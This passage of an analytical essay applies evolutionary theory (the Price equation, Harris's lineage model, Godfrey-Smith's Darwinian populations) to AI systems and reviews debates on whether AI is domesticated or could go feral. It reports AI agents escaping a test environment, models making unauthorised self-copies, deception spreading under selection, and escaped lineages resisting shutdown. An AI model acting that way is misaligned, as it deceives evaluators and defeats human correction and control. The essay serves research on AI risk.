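√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

With ten developers, the standard deviation of the new share due to chance is 10.5 percentage points, four times the 2.6 points that selection adds. With 10,000 independent choices, it is 0.33 points, and the new share will almost certainly be between 11.5% and 13.7%. The standard deviation about equals the effect of selection at 160 choices.

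Selection is easier to distinguish from chance over many generations, because its effects add up while random changes partly cancel. If a trait raises fitness by 1% and 10% of agents have it, selection increases that share by about 0.09 percentage points per generation. Among 10,000 agents, chance typically moves the share by 0.3 points per generation, which hides the effect of selection in any one generation. After about 11 generations, the accumulated effects are similar in size, and after that the effect of selection is larger.

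How well we can tell selection from chance depends on the number of independent choices, which can be far smaller than the number of copies. If five developers each choose a template for 2,000 agents, the population has 10,000 members but its make-up depends on five choices. A habit may appear in thousands of agents because two engineers liked the same template. Similarly, only a few companies train the most capable models, so a trait that several companies' models share could easily be an accident. By contrast, among thousands of separately owned agents, even a modest advantage will be detectable.

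In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imitation that ignores success moves people both ways at equal rates, so its expected effect is zero, although any finite group will still drift. Chance also plays a part when copying does respond to success. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants, who compared themselves with random peers and were more likely to copy those who were doing better. A user would copy a peer whose payoff was one unit higher about 73% of the time, and one whose payoff was one unit lower about 27% of the time. With some random changes to the assistants as well, the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix instead of settling on one type. A single month's data from such a population could show a trait rising or falling even if there is no lasting trend.

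Gardner removes chance from the Price equation by defining fitness as an expectation over all possible outcomes. An assessor can observe only what did happen, so a covariance calculated from real copies includes some chance. The assessor can check for this by reassigning the trait at random among the independent decision-makers many times and counting how often the covariance is as large as the real one, or by waiting for more generations.

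### Fisher's theorem

The usual basis for assuming that selection makes a population fitter on average is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In modern terms, the rate at which selection raises average fitness by changing how common different genes are equals the genetic variance in fitness. A version of the theorem follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. In the example of the 10,000 agents, the variance in fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.0081. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.03 gives an increase of 0.0079, so average fitness rises from 1.0300 to 1.0379 if all copies are exact.

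A variance is never negative, so this part of the change can never lower average fitness. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, separates fitness into a portion that offspring inherit and a portion due to the environment. Only the variance in the inherited portion carries over to the offspring. If an agent leaves more copies only because its owner has a larger budget, its copies under other owners will do no better than average.

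The environment can also change while selection is acting. *Host–parasite coevolution* divides the change in parasites' average fitness into the effect of selection on the parasites and the effect of a changing environment, which includes the evolving hosts. Selection can favour better parasites in every generation without raising their average fitness if the hosts become more resistant at the same rate. The same can happen with AI agents that get past spam filters if the filters keep improving.

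A limit on total resources can keep average fitness constant even if the agents' traits change completely. In a data centre with room for exactly 1,000 agents, the average agent leaves one copy per generation, however strong selection is. Average fitness is therefore a poor measure of how much evolution is taking place.

### Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors

Fisher was writing about living things, whose variation comes from random mutation. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by contrast, a coding agent rewrites its own code to make new agents. The system tests each one on coding problems, keeps an archive of agents, and chooses parents for further changes from that archive. Kenneth Harris published a mathematical model of this kind of evolution in April 2026.

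Harris represents possible programs as points on a tree. Each program designs successors, which design successors of their own, and no lineage returns to an earlier point. A biological population, by contrast, can move back and forth among the same genotypes, because a DNA mutation can roughly undo an earlier one. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors and a fixed fitness, which depends on how much computing resource humans allocate to it. A program with fitness 2 and a 30% chance of designing a certain successor contributes 0.6 units of that successor to the next generation for every unit of itself.

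A program's own fitness can poorly predict how its lineage will grow. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1.1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. If both lineages start at the same size, A's is three times as large as B's after one generation. By the fifth generation, B's lineage is larger, at 5.1 times its starting size compared with 4.4 for A's, and the gap then widens without limit.

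Harris measures long-run success with the *lineage exponent*. If Z(*s*) is the total size of a program's lineage *s* generations after starting with one unit of the program, the exponent is the value that Z(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* increases. It is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B. More exactly, it is the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness over all generations. This value does not exist in some trees, such as those where good and bad periods alternate and each lasts far longer than the one before. For those trees, Harris uses upper and lower limits.

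A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than that of the program it came from, because the program's lineage includes the descendant's whole lineage and so grows at least as fast in the long run. Any branch with a lower exponent than the original program will eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a time.

One of Harris's examples starts with a program of fitness 1. Every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the step halves in size each generation. The first step is 1/2, so the second generation has fitness 1.5 or 0.5. The third has fitness 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 or 0.25. The program at 1.25 is the second best of its generation, but later steps are too small for any of its descendants to exceed 1.5. A lineage that improves at every step approaches 2, and only programs in that lineage have lasting descendants.

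Developers of self-improving agents have run into this problem in practice. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues that addresses a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. The system judges an agent by the combined results of all its descendants. This gives a finite estimate of something like the lineage exponent, but only once those descendants exist.

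### When fitness rises, and when it does not

Average fitness can fall indefinitely in Harris's model. The simplest case is a chain in which each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself. Every generation contains only one kind of program, so selection has no variation to act on. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is negative. Having each program design several successors helps only if some of them are good. A very successful program might design bad successors, and selection cannot bring the program back once it has been replaced.

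Harris examines two conditions that limit the damage. Under the weaker one, at least a fixed fraction η of every program's successors must be as fit as the program or fitter. If *f*\* is the highest fitness that programs can reach or approach arbitrarily closely, the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is then at least η*f*\*. This guarantee is weak. If η is 0.1 and *f*\* is 2, the lower bound is 0.2, and average fitness can keep rising and falling above it.

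The stronger condition is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of leaving a *locked copy*. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's average fitness converges to *f*\*, and almost the whole population ends up close to that value.

Suppose *f*\* is 2 and η is 0.1. The proof compares the growth of locked copies with fitness above 1.9 to the growth of the rest of the population. Some program will eventually reach a fitness of, say, 1.95, and its locked copies then multiply by 1.95 in each generation. In the rest of the population, programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above 1.9 can have more successors, but at least a tenth of those are locked copies that join the first group, which leaves growth of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 outside it.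 The locked copies above 1.9 therefore take over. The same argument works for any threshold below 2, so average fitness must approach 2.

The result sets no limit on how long the change takes. In this example, the ratio of locked copies to the others might grow by a factor of only 1.95/1.9 per generation. Starting from equal numbers, the locked copies could need 178 generations to outnumber the others a hundred to one. If new versions appear weekly, that would take over three years.

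Locked copies are not enough if fitness has no upper bound. Extremely fit programs may keep appearing and leave mostly useless successors, which each time far outnumber the locked copies of earlier programs. Average fitness then reaches arbitrarily high values while a large part of the population has zero fitness. Harris leaves open whether the average could also keep returning to low values.

How closely real AI systems meet the locking condition depends on what happens to old versions. The archive in *Darwin Godel Machine* also protects good designs from being lost, but unlike locked copies, its agents can go on producing modified successors. Open-weight models come closer, since anyone with the file can keep running it unchanged. If a provider deletes each closed model when the next one appears, the condition is not met, and the theorem does not rule out a bad successor replacing a good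 model.

### The result on deception

Convergence to maximum fitness is good for people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Harris shows that under locking and bounded fitness, average usefulness converges to the level typical of the fittest programs, provided that expected usefulness changes smoothly with fitness. Suppose people allocate computing resources to tutoring programs by hours of use. Programs may at first gain hours by teaching better, and later by making students unable to stop. Selection will then keep increasing hours of use after usefulness has started to fall.

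Harris then considers programs that gain resources both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. The model makes three assumptions about this:

1. The contributions to fitness from capability and deception add together.
2. Any level of one can occur with any level of the other.
3. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing a capable successor.

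With locking and bounded fitness, the population then converges to the maximum contribution from both capability and deception. Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3. A program can reach both maxima at once, so the highest possible fitness is 1.8, and average fitness must approach it. If the average contribution from deception stayed at 0.2, average fitness could not exceed 1.7. The contribution from deception must therefore approach its maximum too, even though that maximum is much smaller than capability's.

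Humans decide what earns resources in this model, so it describes a breeder scenario. Deception spreads anyway because the breeders reward what looks good to them. Harris suggests that replacing human judgement with objective criteria would remove this pressure. Some related traits might still appear, since Soubki and colleagues' models learned to follow wrong hints when rewarded only for correct answers.

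The mathematics is sound, so disagreement centres on the assumptions. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that deception adds nothing to a language model's fitness once the model is in use, because its future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. If Boudry is right, the contribution from deception is zero and Harris's result does not apply.

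Boudry's point is strongest for a single running copy of a chatbot, whose provider will not start more copies because it misled one user. It is weaker when a company chooses among candidate models. If testers prefer the candidate that hides its mistakes, and the company releases that one to millions of people, deception has raised its fitness. This is compatible with Drexler's description, since the testers are choosing between sets of parameters. Competition can also favor deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents revise their own strategies while competing in a simulated bidding arena, and found that deceptive strategies emerged, intensified and became stable. This shows that deception can be favored when success is measured by winning bids. The Price equation could help measure how often it is favored in the market for AI systems, given records of which models deceived their evaluators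 and how many copies were made of each.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Keeping up a deception may use effort that could have gone into the task, in which case a program might be unable to reach both maxima at once, and selection would favor a compromise. Or evaluators may punish deception so severely when they catch it that the most deceptive programs get fewer resources than honest ones, in which case the fittest level of deception could be low or zero.

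### What the model leaves out

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, compete strategically or adjust their designs to what the rest of the population is doing. Each program's fitness is fixed, so the arrival of a better rival never lowers it. The fitness of real AI products can change, like that of parasites whose hosts keep evolving. A product that attracted many users last year may attract few now, and a locked copy of it would not keep the fitness that the convergence theorem requires.

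The one-way tree excludes programs with more than one source. Developers already merge models, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes coding agents that modify themselves using evidence from their own and other lineages. Combining lineages could save a trait, useful or harmful, from a lineage that is dying out, which would make the lineage exponent a less reliable guide to which traits last.

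The model also has no random drift, because it tracks the expected amount of each program. That is reasonable for a very large population. In a small one, the program with the best long-run prospects could disappear in the first generation, like the agent that none of the ten developers picked. In the model, deception always wins eventually if it gives a small advantage, but it might never spread among a few companies' products.

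The humans in the model do not learn either. They always apply the same fitness function, however the programs behave. Evaluators who discovered a common form of deception would presumably start to penalise it, which could turn its contribution to fitness negative. But penalising it would also favour programs that deceive in ways the evaluators have not yet discovered, and the model cannot show which effect would be larger.

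## Deciding who controls reproduction

The people in Harris's model never stop rewarding deceptive programs. Whether people can stop in reality depends on who controls the copying, which Lewontin's conditions don't cover. Greyhounds and rats both meet those conditions, but only the greyhounds have owners who decide which of them breed. An assessor who knows only that a population of AI systems can evolve therefore has little idea what it will evolve into.

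*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes a similar point about cultural change. Anyone can define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include such change, so the test is whether the description is useful.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* replaces the yes-or-no test with a set of scales. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains that short definitions are meant both to cover every genuine case of natural selection and to describe a mechanism that explains why populations change, but none does both well. Godfrey-Smith instead places each population in an imaginary space, with one axis for each property that affects how it evolves. *Paradigm* cases, which can produce new and useful structures, occupy one region of this space. *Marginal*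 cases have the relevant properties only to a small degree.

The table lists the five properties that O'Connor describes, with AI examples added.

| Property | What it measures | An AI population where it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity (H) | How faithfully offspring reproduce their parents' traits | A company rewrites each agent's instructions so heavily that copies barely resemble the original |
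| Variation (V) | How much individuals differ | Every running copy of a closed model is identical |
| Competition (α) | How far individuals compete directly to reproduce | Two assistants serve different markets and computing capacity is plentiful |
| Continuity (C) | Whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness | One wrong character in an agent's code stops it from running |
| Intrinsic character (S) | Whether reproductive success depends on what individuals are like, as opposed to their circumstances | Agents disappear when their owners go bankrupt, however well they work |

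Burian's review of Godfrey-Smith's book, both titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, compares populations by how faithfully traits are inherited (H), whether similar variants have similar fitness (C), and how much differences in reproduction depend on the individuals' own features (S). In the paradigm case all three are high, so the population can improve by small steps. If H is high but C and S are low, circumstances determine which individuals survive, and the population drifts. Godfrey-Smith concludes that drift and selection are not opposing forces, and that populations dominated by one or the other differ only in degree. When five developers pick the template for 10,000 agents, for example, S may be low because the choice reflects the developers' habits more than the agents' merits.

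These properties are hard to measure, and Godfrey-Smith suggests scoring them as high, intermediate or low. O'Connor doubts that this is enough. Suppose every possible change to the agents in one population has a moderate effect on fitness, while in another population half the changes have no effect and half have a drastic one. Both might get the same average score for continuity, but they would evolve differently. AI agents can easily resemble the second population, since rewording an agent's notes may do nothing while editing its tools may break it. An assessor should therefore score the trait of concern rather than the whole agent.

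A population can also become less Darwinian over time, which Godfrey-Smith calls *de-Darwinizing*. The cells in an animal's body divide, vary and die, but only the reproductive cells can contribute to the next generation. A skin cell's prospects depend mostly on its position in the body, so S is low. According to Boudry and Friederich, the philosopher Daniel Dennett saw something similar in human culture, where people increasingly design laws and musical instruments that earlier generations developed by trial and error.

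### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is far from the paradigm case. Developers borrow from one another, so traits pass between lineages as well as from parent to offspring. New versions can be large redesigns. Most importantly, people who partly understand the systems both direct the changes and choose among the results. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because a breeder who decides which variants reproduce can steer the outcome even when the variation is random.

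They call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it regains that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI systems are domesticated, on this account, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Selfishness then lowers a system's fitness, because people tend to get rid of systems that seem selfish or deceitful, just as they often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least prevent it from breeding.

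Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection as the same process. Boudry and Friederich accept that this is true in biology but argue that it cannot support the prediction that AI will be selfish, because selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, not when a breeder selects for docility.

They acknowledge two limits to their argument, one of which is that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The prediction that AI will be docile therefore holds only where the people selecting the systems want docility.

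AI systems could also escape human control without undergoing blind selection. Very capable systems might deliberately design their own successors, and Boudry and Friederich suggest that such systems would have no reason to rely on trial and error. But if several of them competed for the same computers, each could plan its own lineage without any of them planning the population as a whole. Lineages could then still spread or disappear for reasons that no system intended.

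### Breeding for ability

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Its breeder scenarios correspond closely to domestication, and its ecosystem scenarios to ferality. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* goes through the paper's examples. The breeder scenarios include repeatedly altering and testing prompts or models, and genetic algorithms, a technique from the 1960s that evolves solutions to a problem. The ecosystem scenarios include Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them.

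The two sides agree that the scenarios differ in danger but disagree about whether breeders of AI can stay in control. Müller and colleagues object that people bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or corn stalk size, and that breeding a cow for better milk does not make it better at escaping. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive capacity. Because people can control animals largely through their greater intelligence, each successful round of breeding AI narrows the intelligence gap that control depends on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals more controllable, and expects selection for intelligence to have the opposite effect on AI.

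The contrast with animals is too sharp. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience, and Belyaev selected foxes only for tameness, so control can itself be the aim of breeding. Developers also train AI systems to follow instructions. The main question is whether selection for obedience keeps up with selection for ability, particularly when the two conflict. An assistant that asks permission before every step is easier to control but slower, and customers may prefer a faster one. Müller and colleagues, in their later reply to Boudry, describe this as a trade-off between utility and controllability.

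Boudry replies that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it, not from cognitive capacity.

Chess computers show that great ability can exist without any tendency to escape. But they are weaker evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only output moves, and no move copies the program or disables an off switch. People choose agents for being good at writing code, finding information and getting past obstacles on real computers, and an agent would need the same abilities to escape human control.

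A reader of Boudry's later post *What Does AI Want?* saw functional self-preservation in a July 2026 incident, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That fits Boudry's view that ability does not bring a drive to survive. But it also supports the concern about control, since the agents got past their restrictions without such a drive.

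### Many breeders with different aims

Boudry and Friederich's argument is most convincing when a single company makes all the copies. Müller and colleagues object that the argument largely presumes central control. They think the situation looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can copy and modify open weights or an agent's template, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread.

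Boudry replies that most domestication happened this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and the different dog breeds, often without meaning to. Boudry argues that because breeders want different things, they are less likely to converge on one kind of AI, selfish or otherwise.

Users' different aims are a good reason to doubt that one personality will take over, but they do not prevent the spread of a trait that suits all of them. Suppose programmers, teachers, advertisers and scammers each copy the models that help them most. They may favour four different styles of conversation, yet all prefer a model that runs on a cheap computer. That trait would spread in every group, and so would a tendency to carry on past obstacles, if all four groups found it useful.

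Müller and colleagues' next objection is that selection acts at several stages. A firm may select for docility, after which platforms select for engagement, for how fast content spreads, or for getting past filters, while attackers select for offensive capability. Suppose that 1% of the versions in circulation pressure users to keep talking, and that platforms make 10% more copies of them each week than of the rest. Their ratio to the other versions starts at 1 to 99. After a year it is

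(1/99) × 1.1^52 ≈ 1.4

so they make up about 59% of the population. If the firm releases a new model only once a year and cannot recall the old ones, its original selection for docility will have had little lasting effect on this trait.

Boudry accepts that this could happen but still considers it breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from the pursuit of profit, not blind evolution. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main psychoactive compound. Boudry thinks such questions are misleading. Human taste already explains the poodle, so there is no need to say that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. According to Burian, Godfrey-Smith similarly argues that crediting genes and cells with aims produces little but confusion.

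The choice of words affects the remedy but not the prediction, since both sides expect selection for engagement to do harm. If a company sets the criterion, regulators can make the company change it, but in an ecosystem no company sets it. In an awkward case between the two, a company may choose the measure, such as hours of use, without choosing or even knowing the trait that selection favours, such as a tendency to make users anxious.

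### Judging systems by their behaviour

In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral*, together with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The letter condenses *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

In the reply, Müller and colleagues defend their claim that even controlled breeding can go wrong. They argue that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which is like judging an organism by its *phenotype*, the set of traits it shows, rather than by its genes. They also argue that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

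Suppose a model fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of including such a failure, and the developer would need about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the released model carries out ten million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. Choosing models by their test scores does almost nothing to remove the flaw, because a model with it nearly always gets the same score as one without it. These figures also assume that the test resembles real use. Some failures occur only in situations that the test leaves out, and running more of the same tasks will not reveal those.

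Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs for millennia by looks and behaviour without understanding the genetics. Boudry and Friederich admit that such breeding sometimes went wrong. Potato varieties, for example, often became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

A grower who finds a poisonous potato can discard the variety, and only the people who ate it are harmed. A company may run millions of copies of one model, and any flaw in the model is in every copy from the first day. The history of breeding shows that people can manage without understanding the mechanism when failures are local and common enough to learn from. It is less reassuring about a failure that is rare, severe and present in every copy.

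Deception would make outward testing even less reliable. In their original paper, Müller and colleagues say that AI systems can already deceive, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks it is premature to call this deception, because a language model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Boudry adds that deception lowers fitness because AI companies retrain models that show it, but this can apply only to deception that the companies detect.

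Another objection, from Boudry and Friederich, is that an AI system that hides selfish aims to pass selection must already have them, so deception cannot explain how selfishness first evolved. To count as Darwinian, deception and selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever selecting effectively against them. This is a good objection to an explanation based on selection alone, but it does not rule out deception that arises in training for some other reason. Müller and colleagues reply that such deception could help AI systems gain the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation, which could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

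### How near the ecosystem scenario is

The most concrete evidence in the reply comes from experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt and language models exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues argue that the latter ability makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

To evolve by natural selection, an escaped AI lineage would need heritable differences and somewhere to run for many generations, as well as the ability to copy itself. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because the viruses reproduce without varying. Variation is probably the easier requirement to meet, since agents already edit their own notes and instructions. Surviving on machines whose owners want to remove the AI could be much harder.

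In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether a "Wuhan moment" for AI was approaching. Boudry thought the comparison was overblown, because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been under selection in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled the reproduction of AI. Müller and colleagues reply that Boudry misread them, and that they meant people knew before the pandemic how such viruses reach humans and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts this too, and thinks that banning markets that sell exotic animals would have reduced the risk but not removed it.

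An escaped AI lineage would start out with the habits its developers had trained into it. One reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* noted that feral dogs similarly differ from wolves because they keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors. How long each habit lasted would depend on its effect on fitness. Politeness might persist for a long time, but a habit of shutting down on request would put a variant at an immediate disadvantage. Imperfect attempts at eradication would also favour variants that resist them.

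Nobody can yet say how soon this could happen, so the two sides also disagree about how to act in the meantime. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that people who apply the principle tend to overlook the harm of going without a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

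Boudry nonetheless allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. Boudry expects a long contest to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the others. The dispute is therefore about how soon AI systems will go feral and how bad it will be. Müller and colleagues also want more than a ban. They say people must keep complete, central control of AI reproduction. Nobody has such control over open-weight models that other people have already downloaded.

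### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss one borderline case, the system of self-modifying coding agents that Harris's model resembles. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which started with a single agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, a parent agent examined its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system discarded any new agent that would not run or could no longer edit code, and added the rest to its archive of possible parents.

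After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The improvements carried over when a newer language model replaced the one used during the run. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19% of problems and the evolved one 59.5%.

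This population is fairly Darwinian on several of Godfrey-Smith's scales. Heredity is high because each child starts from its parent's code. Success depends largely on intrinsic character because all the agents use the same model and face the same kind of test. Continuity is lower because different ways of building the same feature could produce very different scores.

Yet people control which agents reproduce. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of this rule divides the score by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 50% of problems and has four children then gets 0.5/5 = 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be chosen.

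The researchers wrote the rule this way because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. The system also made less progress when it kept no archive and built only on its latest version. The rule is a clear example of a breeder's foresight, because blind selection cannot favour a variant for what its descendants might achieve.

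Müller and colleagues see the system as moving towards an ecosystem because it improves the agents' ability to improve themselves. Boudry replies that human-made benchmarks still largely determine which agents reproduce. Both descriptions are accurate, since the agents now produce much of the variation but cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every lineage.

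Later systems have started to change this division of labour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. This gives an agent more control over variation but none over which agents reproduce. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Its main experiments keep a parent-selection rule written by people, but it includes preliminary tests of improving that rule automatically. If agents took over the choice of parents, people would still write the tests, but if agents took over the tests as well, people could only end the run.

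Even now, controlling reproduction does not guarantee good results. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks fail to measure qualities such as safety, the system could amplify unwanted behaviour from one generation to the next. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but an agent that wrote working code with security holes could still score well and leave many descendants.

### Placing a population between the two scenarios

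Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful, but argue that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. There are no agreed thresholds yet. An assessor can still learn a good deal by asking who can stop the copying, who sets the criteria for what gets copied, and whether the people choosing what to copy can see the trait that matters.

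The assessor should look for a person or organisation able to end a variant's reproduction everywhere, and ask how long it would take. Someone who can stop the process does not necessarily choose which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich quote an imaginary example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory, and the winners get to reproduce. The park's builders might be able to close it, but they do not decide which robots reproduce.

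The criteria for copying a system may be a written test, a manager's impression, hours of use, or survival alone. If people set the criteria, it helps to ask whether they chose the trait itself or only a measure that happens to reward it. Whether they can see the trait depends on how often it shows and whether it would appear in a test at all.

| Population | Who can stop the copying | Who sets the criteria | Can they see a harmful trait? |
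|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers, by ending the run | The researchers, through coding benchmarks | Only if it lowers scores or someone reads the code |
| Versions of a closed chatbot | The provider | The provider, under pressure from customers | Often, unless it is rare or passes for good service |
| Fine-tuned open-weight models | Each user, for their own copies only | Thousands of users with different aims | Each user sees only a small part of the model's behaviour |
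| Agents that copy themselves on hijacked servers | Server owners, one machine at a time | Nobody; whatever survives and copies itself spreads | Nobody is choosing |

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the closed chatbot belong to the breeder scenario, and the agents on hijacked servers belong to the ecosystem scenario. Open-weight models fall in between, because people choose every copy but nobody controls the population. A population can also move from one scenario towards the other without any change to the software. If a company lets its agents start new agents whenever they need help, and its staff stop checking which ones the agents copy, survival and convenience will begin to replace the company's criteria for what gets copied, even while the company can still switch everything off.

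## Testing the argument that selection favours selfish and power-seeking AI systems

Agents on hijacked servers would have no breeder to please, and both sides of the dispute about domestication expect selection among them to go badly. Hendrycks makes a stronger claim, that competition will lead companies and governments to favour selfish, power-seeking AI systems even while people still choose which ones to copy. The argument has four premises, and each needs something different in order to be true:

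1. Firms and militaries compete, so they hand more decisions to AI systems and prefer those with fewer constraints. This is true only if such systems do better for their buyers after fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and if rivals cannot agree to hold back.
2. Natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development and outweighs developers' safety measures. This requires many different systems, fast turnover and strong competition.
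3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish systems. This requires the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature to fail between AI systems and people.
4. Selfish systems that are more capable than people end human control. This requires a kind of selfishness that stops people from correcting a system or switching it off.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly in this argument. He applies it to AI systems so charming that people would be upset to lose them, to systems that help developers build more capable but less interpretable successors, and to systems that help other AI systems but not people. Selfishness in this sense could spread widely without threatening human control, so evidence that selection favours it is not by itself evidence that people will lose control.

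### Whether competitors prefer fewer constraints

Hendrycks compares an agent whose rule is "don't break the law" with one whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and has extra options, so it should achieve more in the long run. War could increase the competitive pressure. In Hendrycks's example, leaders expect certain defeat if only the enemy deploys autonomous weapons, so they might well deploy their own despite a 10% chance of losing control of them.

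But extra options are not always an advantage. People want a banking agent that cannot empty their accounts, and a firm that can prove its agent has this limit may win customers from one that can't. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition often rewards safety in this way. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Governments also have reason to be careful, since even a hostile state does not want its own weapons to attack it.

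Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example, but credits the regulator for its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve new aircraft designs, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. Passengers and regulators probably both contributed to the fall. Either way, aviation shows that strong competition does not have to erode safety.

The airline example is a favourable case, however, because a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. Hendrycks also describes Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The extra pollution mostly harmed other people, so drivers had little reason to change brands. An AI company can expect to lose customers if its system noticeably harms them, but it may lose none if the harm falls on outsiders or stays hidden.

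### How strong selection is, and what it favours

According to Hendrycks, natural selection is certain once the basic conditions hold, and only its intensity is in question. Selection will be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce. Anyone who thinks selection will be negligible must therefore argue that adaptation will be slow, variety small and competition weak.

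This argument leaves out the direction of selection. A guide-dog school that breeds only from the calmest tenth of its dogs selects intensely against aggression. Fierce competition between AI companies would speed up the spread of whatever makes people copy a system, which might be accuracy or a low price.

Hendrycks replies that the people choosing AI systems have little real choice, because they must pick the most competitive system or fall behind. In his view, almost all industrial AI development therefore already proceeds by natural selection. Counting these choices as natural selection makes it easier to accept that selection is a dominant force, but harder to show that it favours selfishness, since deliberate choices need not favour the same traits as blind selection. The paper's main examples of selfishness are lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that lay their eggs in other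 birds' nests, and both behaviours evolved without anyone choosing them.

### Why cooperation needs a mechanism

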